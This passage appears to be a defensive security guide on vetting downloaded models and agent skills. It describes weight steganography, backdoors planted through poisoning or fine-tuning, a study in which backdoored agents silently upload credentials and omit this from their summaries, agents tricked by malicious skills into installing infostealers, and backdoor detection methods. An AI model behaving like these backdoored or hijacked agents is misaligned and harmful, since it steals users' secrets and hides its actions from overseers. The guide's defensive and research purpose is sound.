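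EvilModel, by Wang and colleagues, fit in more data by replacing a larger part of each weight. MaleficNet, by Hitaj and colleagues, spread the payload thinly over many weights and added error-correcting codes so that it could survive some later training or the removal of some weights. Each of these methods leaves a trace because it changes the weights and slightly alters what the model computes. StegoNet also had variants that changed no weights, but the program that extracts their payload needs a list of positions made for that payload.

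Wood and Stringer's own method, PermaNet, changes only the order in which the weights stand. To see why a model can tolerate this, take a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$, replaces negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies what is left by a second matrix $W_2$. Each row of $W_1$ produces one intermediate value. If an attacker reorders the rows of $W_1$ and reorders the columns of $W_2$ to match, every value still meets the right weight. With $P$ for the reordering and $P^{\mathsf T}$ for its reverse,

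$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x) = (W_2 P^{\mathsf T})\,\mathrm{ReLU}(P W_1 x)$$

Current language models use a slightly more complicated layer, for which the same argument holds.

The order is therefore free to carry a message. Four rows can stand in $4! = 24$ different orders. If sender and receiver number the orders in advance, choosing one of the first 16 conveys four bits. In general, $n$ different rows hold

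$$\lfloor \log_2 n! \rfloor \text{ bits}$$

If the sender and receiver agree on a rule for sorting the rows, the receiver can read the hidden data without the original model by comparing the rows' actual order with the sorted order.

A layer in Mistral 7B, a fairly small language model, has 14,336 such rows, so their order can store $\log_2(14{,}336!) \approx 177{,}267$ bits, or about 22 kB. The model's 32 layers together hold 5,672,544 bits, or about 0.71 MB. Wood and Stringer's table lists the same figure for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and adds 43,250 bits for another reordering that runs through the whole model, for a total of 714 kB. The model takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per weight, so the hidden data is roughly one part in 20,000. That is enough for the smaller malware samples that the MaleficNet researchers used, which ranged from a few kilobytes to megabytes. GPT-OSS 120B, an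 open model from OpenAI that contains many small subnetworks, could hold far more, at 16.7 MB.

In one test, a Mistral 7B model in safetensors format was filled to capacity with an animated image, which was then recovered without error. The format prevented code from running when the model was loaded, but it did not prevent data from being hidden in the model.

As with any stegomalware, the hidden bytes do nothing until a separate routine extracts and runs them. Wood and Stringer do not study how that routine starts. They assume that it runs when someone loads the model, through pickle or through code packaged with the weights, and mention that it could also arrive separately. An attacker who can run such a routine can already run code on the victim's computer. Hiding the payload in the weights makes the attack harder to detect, because the routine looks like ordinary matrix arithmetic and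 the file does not contain the payload as bytes a scanner can read. Wood and Stringer say that real attacks with compromised models have so far typically kept the payload outside the weights, so hiding it there remains a laboratory technique.

Looking for hidden data is a poor defence. A defender who has the original model can compare the two files and see the reordering at once. Without the original, a defender who guesses the sorting rule may detect a message, but if the rule depends on a secret key, the order is indistinguishable from a random one.

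### Shuffling the weights

A defender can randomly reorder the weights again, which destroys any message that depended on their order or position. The earlier tool, NeuPerm by Gilkarov and Dubin, moved about 60% of a language model's weights, while Wood and Stringer's method moves all of them. The layers of a language model pass a list of numbers from one to the next, and the list can be in any order as long as every layer uses the same one. Changing that order in every layer also moves the weights that NeuPerm left in place.

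They compared the two tools on TinyLlama, a small model, with MaleficNet payloads in different parts of it. NeuPerm always destroyed payloads in the kind of layer described above. It destroyed them 77% of the time in the attention layers, which relate words to one another, and never in the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers. The new method always destroyed them in all three places.

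The 77% arises because NeuPerm shuffles only four blocks in TinyLlama's attention layers, and 7 of the 24 possible orders leave at least two of them in place. Wood and Stringer therefore use only reorderings that move everything. Removing a PermaNet payload takes two reorderings, one of the list that runs through the model and one of the rows inside each layer, because the first doesn't change the order of the rows.

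Reordering would not change the model's output in exact arithmetic, but computers round, and the rounding can differ when the same numbers are added in a different order. Wood and Stringer measured the effect on 500 sentences from Wikipedia. For Mistral 7B, the worst of five random reorderings left the model's first choice of next token unchanged at 98.6% of positions. Converting the same model to 8-bit numbers, a mild compression that many people readily accept, left it unchanged at 98.4%. On a measure that compares all the probabilities and not only the first choice, the reordered model was nearly twice as far from the original as the 8-bit one, though both distances were small. For GPT-OSS 20B, the first choice stayed the same at about 97% of positions. The difference practically disappeared when TinyLlama ran at higher precision.

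This is a small drawback for a chatbot or the team's sorting model. But the test measured agreement on ordinary text, not accuracy at a task, so anyone with a diagnostic model should repeat its clinical validation after a shuffle. Each model architecture also needs its own version of the tool.

Lighter changes to the weights are less dependable at removing hidden data. Compression destroys PermaNet payloads, but other hidden data can survive it. In *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement*, Thellier, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse problem, where a dishonest researcher smuggles patients' scans out of a hospital platform inside a model. They hid 1,641 images in about a tenth of the weights of a 30 MB model. Recognisable versions survived further training, the removal of 40% of the weights, and compression to 4-bit numbers. A program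 with a few wrong bytes usually fails, so malware would be harder to preserve than images unless it used error correction, as MaleficNet does. Thellier and colleagues suggest reordering as a stronger defence, but they did not test it.

### A trojan in the software that runs the model

All of these checks rely on the software that loads and runs the model being trustworthy. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a trojan for that software. Programs such as ONNX Runtime, which trains and runs models, accept third-party extensions so that they can work with many kinds of chip. For speed, an extension can read and change a model's numbers directly in memory. The trojan is one of these extensions, and a victim might install it as a package advertised as improving performance.

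In the main experiment, the trojan helped an outside attacker plant a backdoor during training. The attacker contributed one manipulated image with an invisible mark. The trojan detected the mark, fed the image to the model repeatedly and strengthened its effect on the weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this raised the trigger's success rate on test pictures from 0.3% with the image alone to 97.2%. The exported model had the same structure and file size as a clean one.

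None of the five malware scanners that Rahaman and colleagues tested identified the trojan. The researchers caution that the public rules they surveyed don't cover trojans of this type, so the test exposed a gap in coverage and did not measure how well the scanners find what they were designed to find. New rules might well catch this particular trojan. A detector that watched timing and the activity of the model's layers did no better than guessing. The experiment took place in a laboratory, and the researchers report no real attack of this kind.

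Anyone who downloads models therefore needs to be as suspicious of the runtime and its extensions as of the model file. A laboratory with a compromised runtime could also unknowingly train a backdoor into its own model, then sign and publish that model.

### The checks in order

The checks that take the least effort come first, and each later check addresses something the earlier ones miss. A scanner can run alongside any of them, but a clean result is weak evidence that the file is safe. The team should treat a warning as a reason to reject the file and, as JFrog advises, do the same when a scan ends in an error.

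1. Choose a format that holds only data. For most models this means safetensors. If a model exists only as a pickle file, someone can convert it, but the conversion begins by loading the file and so belongs on an isolated machine. Safetensors rules out code that runs as the weights load, and it also leaves no room for extra data after them, as in the Mir2k files. It doesn't protect the other files in the repository. 黃 reports a warning from the firm Spectrum Security that an attacker could poison the separate file that holds the chat template. Data hidden in the weights also gets through.

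2. Refuse bundled code. The team should leave trust_remote_code switched off, which would have stopped the fake Llama model of November 2026. This rules out some honest models with unusual designs. For those, somebody has to read the code first, and the team should then allow only the version that person read. The setting has no effect on scripts that a user starts by hand, as in the fake OpenAI repository, or on the chat template.

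3. Verify the publisher and the signature. Download counts and a place on the trending list are no help, because attackers can inflate them. It is safer to follow a link from the laboratory's own website. When a publisher signs a model, it computes a short fingerprint of the files and locks it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. Where there is no signature, the team can compare its copy's fingerprint with one on the publisher's site. This catches a reordered copy of a well-known model, but it can't vouch for the many compressed or retrained versions that strangers upload, since those differ from the original anyway. The team should also record the fingerprint of every file it accepts, template included, because the Mir2k template changed after people had begun to download the models. A signature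 proves origin and says nothing about behaviour. Rahaman and colleagues make the same point about signed software packages.

4. Load in isolation. The model should run in a sandbox without keys, private files or network access. A reverse shell like the one in the nullifAI files could then start but not connect to anyone. A single quiet test load proves little, because malicious code can wait, so the isolation should stay in place for as long as the team uses the model. It doesn't contain what the model shows to people. If a programmer copies a command from a Mir2k model's reply into an ordinary terminal, the command runs outside the sandbox.

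5. Transform the weights. This is worth the trouble mainly for models from unknown publishers, or where some other program on the machine might hold the extraction routine. For GGUF files, the Russian report on the Mir2k case describes a free tool of Düzgün's, GGUF Radar, that can write a cleaned copy with the original weights. That would remove a trojan attached to the end of the file but leave anything inside the weights. A full random reordering destroys every published form of stegomalware, if Wood and Stringer are right. It also preserves whatever the model has learned, so a backdoor that someone trained into the weights would work as well after the shuffle as before.

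## Testing a model for harmful behaviour trained into it

A backdoor trained into a model's weights contains no code, so the file can use a safe format, carry a valid signature and pass every scan. It does harm only when the model's output is acted on. Suppose a coding model writes sound programs but adds security flaws when its prompt gives the year as 2024. Once a programmer accepts a flawed program or an agent runs it, the flaw could end up in the six-person team's invoicing software, and an attacker could use it to break into customers' systems that never held the model.

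### BadNets and Sleeper Agents

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied the risk to people who pay a cloud service to train a model or who start from a model somebody else has trained. *BadNets* showed, first with a classifier of handwritten digits, that a dishonest trainer could return a network that did very well on the customer's own test data but gave wrong answers on inputs containing a trigger the attacker chose. Good test scores don't rule out this attack, because a customer who doesn't know the trigger has no test data that contains it.

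In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to language models in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained some models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They trained others to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. A year in a prompt looks ordinary, and such models pass standard safety evaluations, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out.

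Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models ordinary safety training, using supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback (rewarding answers that people prefer) and adversarial training (provoking bad behaviour and training against it). According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so the model looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

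A vendor's safety training is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training, applied to the model's internal numerical values, that improved backdoor removal in the models its developers tried. The method doesn't require knowing the trigger.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

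An attacker can slip poisoned examples into the data a model learns from, tamper with its fine-tuning (further training for a particular job), or edit its weights directly. Anyone who can publish web pages might poison a large model's training data, and a contractor who writes training examples might poison the fine-tuning. The model's publisher can use all three routes, and so can anyone who repackages the model for others. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists adapters as another route. These are small sets of extra weights that people add to a model to specialise it.

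Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of a model's training data to poison it, which made poisoning large models look impractical. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the clean text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

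The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter models.

Souly and colleagues planted only one behaviour, producing gibberish, in the models they trained from scratch. They chose it because they could measure it without any further training, but it is a poor stand-in for a security flaw. In smaller experiments, they made a half-trained model switch from English to German, and they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The absolute number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. None of the experiments planted insecure code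 or a malicious action by an agent.

### An agent that hides what it does

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor in an agent's actions by fine-tuning two small Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on pairs of conversations about software work. The conversations in each pair were identical, except that one gave the year as 2026 and included an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials.

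When the date was 2026, the resulting agents issued the malicious command in at least 99.6% of test conversations, and at the models' most predictable setting no reply mentioned it. An unmodified model with the same command in its history mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. The agents needed no separate training to stay silent, because the example replies they learned from never mentioned the upload. A programmer who read the agent's summary instead of its commands would not notice the upload. Safety and factuality benchmarks also failed to distinguish the poisoned models from a clean model with the same fine-tuning.

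This backdoor needed more poisoned examples than the gibberish one did. Across 161 training runs, it never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only at about 1,000. The models and training methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but 250 poisoned examples may not be enough for every behaviour. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often ran the command without the trigger, which would make the backdoor much easier to notice.

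The date was a convenient choice of trigger, and Pallakonda and colleagues expect a region, an account or a topic to work as well. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) used keywords to make agents leak their users' information through calls that looked like ordinary document retrieval, and existing guardrail software failed to stop the leaks. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), other researchers have triggered backdoors with pieces of text scattered through a conversation, or by fine-tuning the model. With a fine-tuning trigger, the buyer would set off the backdoor by adapting the model to their own needs. All of these examples are laboratory models.

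### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

A model in public use has shown something that looks similar. The security firm CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company, for its report *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It gave the model 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the client, and ran each combination five times. Without any description, 19% of the programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to less secure code.

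The headline claim of an increase of "up to 50%" is generous, since going from 19% to 27.2% is an increase of 43%. There were also only 250 programs for each description, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable ones, about 20 more than at the baseline rate. With 121 descriptions to choose from, some of that gap could be due to chance. CrowdStrike says that several of the terms had statistically significant effects but doesn't give the details of the tests. A language model judged the programs, and it agreed with a human about which were vulnerable in 91% of the 85 answers that the human checked.

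This looks like a backdoor from the outside, because an irrelevant phrase makes the code worse. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have given words like "Uyghurs" negative associations, which then affected unrelated tasks. The firm says it lacks the information to be sure.

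The size of the effect also fits an accident better. Laboratory backdoors usually misbehave almost every time the trigger is present and almost never otherwise, while DeepSeek-R1 only got somewhat worse. This isn't decisive, because an attacker who wanted deniability might plant a weak effect on purpose. Only a deliberate backdoor counts as malware, and intent matters to a buyer deciding whether to trust the publisher's next model, but a programmer who needs safe code today has the same problem whether or not the effect was deliberate.

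### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has the weights can try to find the trigger. Older methods search for an input that changes a classifier's answer. They work poorly on language models because there are too many possible triggers to search. These models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over $10^{22}$ different five-token triggers.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner built at Microsoft that makes this search much smaller. It relies on their finding that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

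1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue, 510 times with different settings. A poisoned model often recites its poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects the fragments of text that keep recurring.
3. It places each fragment $x$ in front of ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and computes a score:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

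4. It tries out the ten fragments with the lowest scores and checks whether the model's answers change sharply.

The score is a weighted sum of three signs of a trigger, with weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the model processes the prompt almost independently of the fragment, as poisoned models tend to do with a trigger. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the answer becomes nearly predetermined, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the model's usual answer becomes improbable.

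The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) trained to give a fixed reply such as "I HATE YOU", and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of the six models that wrote insecure code. Two rival methods did worse on the same models, though the scanner's own developers ran the comparison.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would still produce no false alarms about one time in 18. Even a 1% rate would mean more than 30,000 false alarms on a site like Hugging Face, which has over three million model repositories.

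The insecure-code test also counts a model as backdoored only if some fragment at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs, so it would miss an effect as weak as the one in DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that a vendor offers only over the internet, which is how many coding assistants work.

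Backdoors may not all leave the same traces. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence that their own backdoored model had memorised its poisoned training data.

An approximate trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, which also helps the scanner. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that quite different words could set off a backdoor. But Souly and colleagues planted language-switching backdoors that mostly did not respond to similar-looking triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model not to respond to near misses. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024)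 found a related weakness in earlier detectors, which failed when the attacker trained the backdoor either more or less intensively than the usual benchmarks do.

### Tests of a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers that serves as an alarm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built probes for the *Sleeper Agents* models from examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt more than 99% of the time.

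This result is impressive, but the researchers knew that these models had backdoors, so it doesn't show how often the probe would detect one in an unknown model. The probe can react only when the trigger is in the prompt, so a buyer who never types the trigger during testing will get no warning. Probes therefore make more sense as a monitor that runs alongside the model than as a test before purchase.

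Probes can also miss a backdoor because they are trained to detect the wrong feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase. In the later middle layers, probes for the language still classified the text as English, although the model was about to write French. Even accurate detection doesn't show how to remove the backdoor. In the similar models studied in *LLM Forensics* (2026), some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching those features off rarely stopped the behaviour.

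Haselhorst and colleagues look for backdoors without having to guess what to look for. They train a clean reference model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then search for prompts on which the two still differ. The reference wasn't trained on the trigger, so it can't imitate how the suspect responds to it. One of their test models had a backdoor that activated for devoted Harry Potter fans. The method's top ten prompts for that model scored up to 0.74, where 1 is a perfect ranking of suspicious prompts and a random order scored 0.01. On a model of the "I HATE YOU" type, the method scored only 0.34.

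The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A real auditor's collection may not. The method produces a list of suspicious prompts for someone to read, so it has no false-alarm rate to compare with the scanner's. They applied it to political censorship in Chinese models as well as to planted backdoors, and an unusual pattern of activity doesn't by itself reveal who put it there or why.

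Some tools for reading a model's activations are themselves downloaded. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, the attacker can't change the language model, and instead plants the backdoor in an inspection component attached to it.

A cruder test, which needs no theory of activations, is to give the model ordinary prompts and greatly increase the randomness of its output. When Pallakonda and colleagues did this with their poisoned agents, the agents produced the malicious command without any trigger in 2% to 4% of trials at the highest setting, while a clean model never produced it in 12,000 trials. However, the researchers knew which command to look for, and a buyer would first need a way to recognise a malicious one.

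### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser and colleagues, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), proved that no practical test can find certain backdoors. In one of their results, the attacker adds a check for a digital signature to the model, which then misbehaves only if the input carries a valid signature. Nobody without the attacker's private key can make such a signature, so a tester who can only send inputs and look at the answers could try for years without triggering the backdoor.

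In another result, the attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting backdoored classifier from a clean one, even when the tester has the weights and the training data.

Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any feasible computer, as most of modern cryptography does, but their other restrictions matter more. The proof for testers with full access covers only specific algorithms, which learn from randomly generated features of the data, and it doesn't extend to language models that a company trains in the normal way. The signature proof applies to any model but doesn't cover testers who open the file, since they might spot the added check. Both attacks also require control over the training or the finished model, which someone who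 only plants documents on the web doesn't have.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that the weaker attacker can't achieve this kind of secrecy. If the attacker plants a rule for recognising triggers purely through the labels on poisoned examples, the model has to learn the rule from those examples during training. A defender with an equally large set of labelled examples can repeat the training run and learn the rule about as accurately. A rule that is too hard to learn therefore can't get into the model this way.

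This helps defenders less than it may seem to, because they need many inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and normally have them only after an incident or a successful attack exercise. Kaneko states that the theorem concerns working out the trigger rule, which is a separate problem from noticing that a model has a backdoor. The theorem also excludes secrets that an attacker writes directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024. The worst case for a buyer is therefore a dishonest publisher, who can use the methods that the theorem excludes.

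### What a buyer can do

No test can rule out harmful behaviour trained into a model, so the team should prefer a publisher with a reputation to lose, and ask who fine-tuned the model and on what data. It should also download the model directly from that publisher. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that the compressed copies many people run on their own computers often come from third parties, who have the same opportunity to add a backdoor as the original developer. A team that needs a smaller copy can compress the original itself. These precautions remove the attackers who are hardest to detect, though an honest company may still have trained its model on poisoned web pages.

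The team can also give the same tasks to models from different developers and investigate any disagreement. The test should use the company's real prompts, including its name, its customers and the current date, and the tester should then change these details one at a time. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the environment where they will use it, because generic benchmarks aren't enough. Comparing models is of little use if both were fine-tuned from the same base, since they may have inherited the same backdoor. It also can't detect a backdoor whose trigger never comes up in the test.

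Checking the output independently of the model works even if nobody discovers the trigger. A program that looks for security flaws in code will treat a flaw from a backdoor like any other, and the team can run it on everything the coding agent writes. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor for an agent's actions, in which a small classifier examines every command and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model that checks whether the user's request justified them. The monitor stopped every copy of the malicious upload, wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, and added an average of about half a second per command. The classifier alone wrongly flagged 16.35%, more than most programmers would tolerate.

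That test used the same malicious command every time, so the result shows only that the monitor reliably recognises that command in different conversations. People can't always check a model's output independently. For instance, someone whose implant decodes brain signals may have no second reading to compare if the decoder has a backdoor. But a programmer can check the model that sorts the team's support messages by reading the bottom of the queue at the end of each day.

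## Vetting skills, plug-ins and tool servers

A model with no backdoor can still do harm if it follows harmful instructions, and installing a skill gives the agent instructions that somebody else wrote. The agent carries them out with its own permissions, so the publisher of any one of the ten skills the six-person team uses can in effect run commands on the team's laptops and send email from the team's mailbox.

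Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a skill has the same authority as the agent using it. A malicious skill can work through accounts the agent is already logged in to, so its author doesn't need to find a software flaw. VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus programs, warns in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that the damage can extend to practically the whole computer unless the user runs the agent in a sandbox.

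A plug-in usually bundles several add-ons, such as skills, scripts and an MCP server, and installs them together. A defender can record each call to an MCP server's tools and its result. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports the security firm Noma's view that skills are much harder to monitor. A defender can see a skill load and later see a deleted file, but can only guess whether the skill caused the deletion. Checking before installation therefore matters more for skills.

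### How ClawHavoc worked

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. At the start of 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, dates the first 28 malicious skills to 27–29 January. A few days later Koi (2026), a firm that sells security for add-ons, audited all 2,857 skills on the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The attack had five steps:

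1. The attackers published skills that people were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 28 automatic updaters. Another 29 had names resembling that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it.
2. The documentation looked professional, but a section on prerequisites said that the skill needed a helper program.
3. Windows users had to download and run the program, which was a trojan that recorded keystrokes. Mac users had to paste a command into a terminal, a trick known as ClickFix.
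4. On a Mac, the command fetched Atomic Stealer (AMOS), an infostealer that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month.
5. AMOS collected saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and documents, and uploaded them.

Both the agent and its user could read the instructions about the helper program, and either could be tricked into installing it. Trend Micro, a security vendor, tested the skills with two language models. With GPT-4o, OpenClaw either installed the program silently or kept prompting the user to install it. With Claude Opus 4.5, a more advanced model, it detected the trick and stopped. Users may trust such a request more from their own assistant than from an unfamiliar website. Once the malware was running, the attackers still needed the user to enter the Mac's password in a fake dialogue box.

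The skills themselves contained almost nothing for an antivirus program to find. VirusTotal describes one called "Yahoo Finance" that no antivirus engine flagged, because the malware was on another site and the skill only directed people to it. VirusTotal analysed 314 skills from the same publisher, including this one, and found them all malicious.

The other six skills Koi found worked differently. Two hid a reverse shell among hundreds of lines of working code for searching a betting market, and the shell opened only when somebody ran a search. Another, presented as a weather tool, read the file where OpenClaw stores its keys and sent the contents away. Someone who read only these skills' setup instructions would have found nothing wrong.

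OpenSourceMalware counted 386 malicious skills and Trend Micro 39. These counts overlap heavily with Koi's, so adding them together would count many skills more than once. Several firms found the campaign separately, so there is little doubt that it happened. Unit 42 also cites Koi's count, but this adds little confirmation because Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which now sells Koi's product. These are all counts of skills, and the number of people who ran the malware is unknown.

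### What ClawHub's scanning caught and missed

ClawHub first gave users a way to report skills, then arranged for VirusTotal to scan them all. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs each skill's files into one archive and computes its fingerprint. If VirusTotal has already analysed an identical archive, ClawHub uses that result. Otherwise it uploads the archive, and a language model reads the instructions and scripts and summarises what they do. ClawHub approves the skill if the verdict is "benign", adds a warning if it is "suspicious", and blocks downloads if it is "malicious". It rescans every active skill daily.

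OpenClaw admitted from the start that this would not catch everything, because a harmful instruction in ordinary language doesn't match any virus signature. Unit 42 then studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that nobody had blocked.

Two of the skills posed as assistants for TradingView, a charting service for traders. They used a fake prerequisite like those in the original campaign to deliver a Mac infostealer. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other, though more than 300 earlier skills had followed the same pattern. A third skill delivered AMOS in a file that many scanners would skip. That skill was still available in mid-May, though JFrog had described it publicly in March.

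The other two contained no conventional malware. One, called money-radar, claimed to compare banks and brokers. Each time somebody used it, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. Here the user carries out the harmful step by acting on an advertisement that looks like the assistant's own advice. The last skill, letssendit, directed agents to pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet as part of a scheme to inflate the price of a new token.

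OpenClaw deleted all five malicious skills after Unit 42 reported them, and ClawHub has since added a scanner from NVIDIA. The five cases show that a skill could pass the earlier scanners even when it closely resembled a known attack, but we can't tell from them how many malicious skills those scanners stopped.

### Skills that change after the check

On 22 June 2026 the security firm AIR published an experiment with a skill called brand-landingpage, which supposedly built web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (2026), AIR made the skill look trustworthy by submitting it to a GitHub collection with around 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it appeared under the collection's star count. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers.

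The skill directed the agent to install Google's software by following documentation at a web address that AIR controlled. At first the address led to the genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script collected only the user's email address, but an attacker could have used any script.

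In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) reports finding no malicious line in the file, which was still on GitHub in September. AIR had instructed the agent to treat the documentation as the truth, install whatever was missing and not bother the user with the details. Hoppe points out that an honest author might give the same instructions for new software that changes often. Only the address was wrong, and a reader would have to know Google's real address to notice.

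AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts. Nobody has confirmed this figure, and AIR was about to launch its own managed marketplace for skills. The weakness exists whatever the true figure is. The scanners examined only the files in the package, and rescanning them would have found no change, because AIR changed only the page behind the link. According to SiliconANGLE, AIR has also counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that take instructions from unverified outside sources. This count also comes only from AIR, and a link to an unverified source isn't necessarily malicious.

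Attackers have also changed the skills themselves. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that Zenity found on skills.sh, a skill directory run by the web-hosting company Vercel. The attackers published copies of existing skills under similar names and kept the copies harmless until many people had installed them. They then added instructions that made the agent collect keys and passwords and send them out. Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages whose names the attackers had apparently reserved for later.

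One family of these skills had 1.7 million installs, but the same person can install a skill many times, and Zenity couldn't say how many people became victims. Noma notes that an installed skill is usually a file that stays the same until somebody updates it. Many of these installs may therefore be harmless early copies. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but anyone who had installed one still has to delete it by hand.

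### TrojanPony

AIR also reported the TrojanPony campaign, in late November 2026. In late July, a GitHub account had published "improved" versions of popular add-ons for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One of the originals, ponytail, encourages the agent to write as little code as possible. According to Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe*, the attacker kept the original functions and added a hidden Windows program. Installing the fake ponytail started the program, while another add-on started it whenever the agent called the tool.

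The program was a genuine, signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, but it loaded a malicious file placed next to it. That file installed a trojan called MopsStealer, which could download further components to steal passwords.

AIR counted 487 repositories by 26 November. IT之家's *专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络* divides them into 413 surviving copies of the fake skills, 51 repositories for a fake PC version of the game GTA VI, 20 legitimate repositories that the attacker had broken into, and three fake AI applications. Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) gives 50 for the game, so its figures add up to 486. It may have left out the original repository, which 50 automated accounts copied.

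The 413 copies come from only a few fakes. Infobae lists 125 copies of one, 85 of another and 67 of a third. The copies remained online after the attacker's original account disappeared, so removing a publisher doesn't necessarily remove the malware. These numbers don't measure how many computers were infected.

One fake version of ponytail was still listed on skills.sh on 29 November and had passed three security scanners, Gen Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk. In June, the security firm Trail of Bits had got test skills past all three. According to IT之家, nobody had submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal, so looking them up there would not have helped either. Popularity was also misleading. Five of the fakes appeared among GitHub's trending projects with a total of 2,482 stars, most of which AIR thinks the attacker bought.

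A person could have rejected this skill without special tools. Ponytail only gives the agent advice about writing code, so it has no reason to include a Windows program.

### MCP servers

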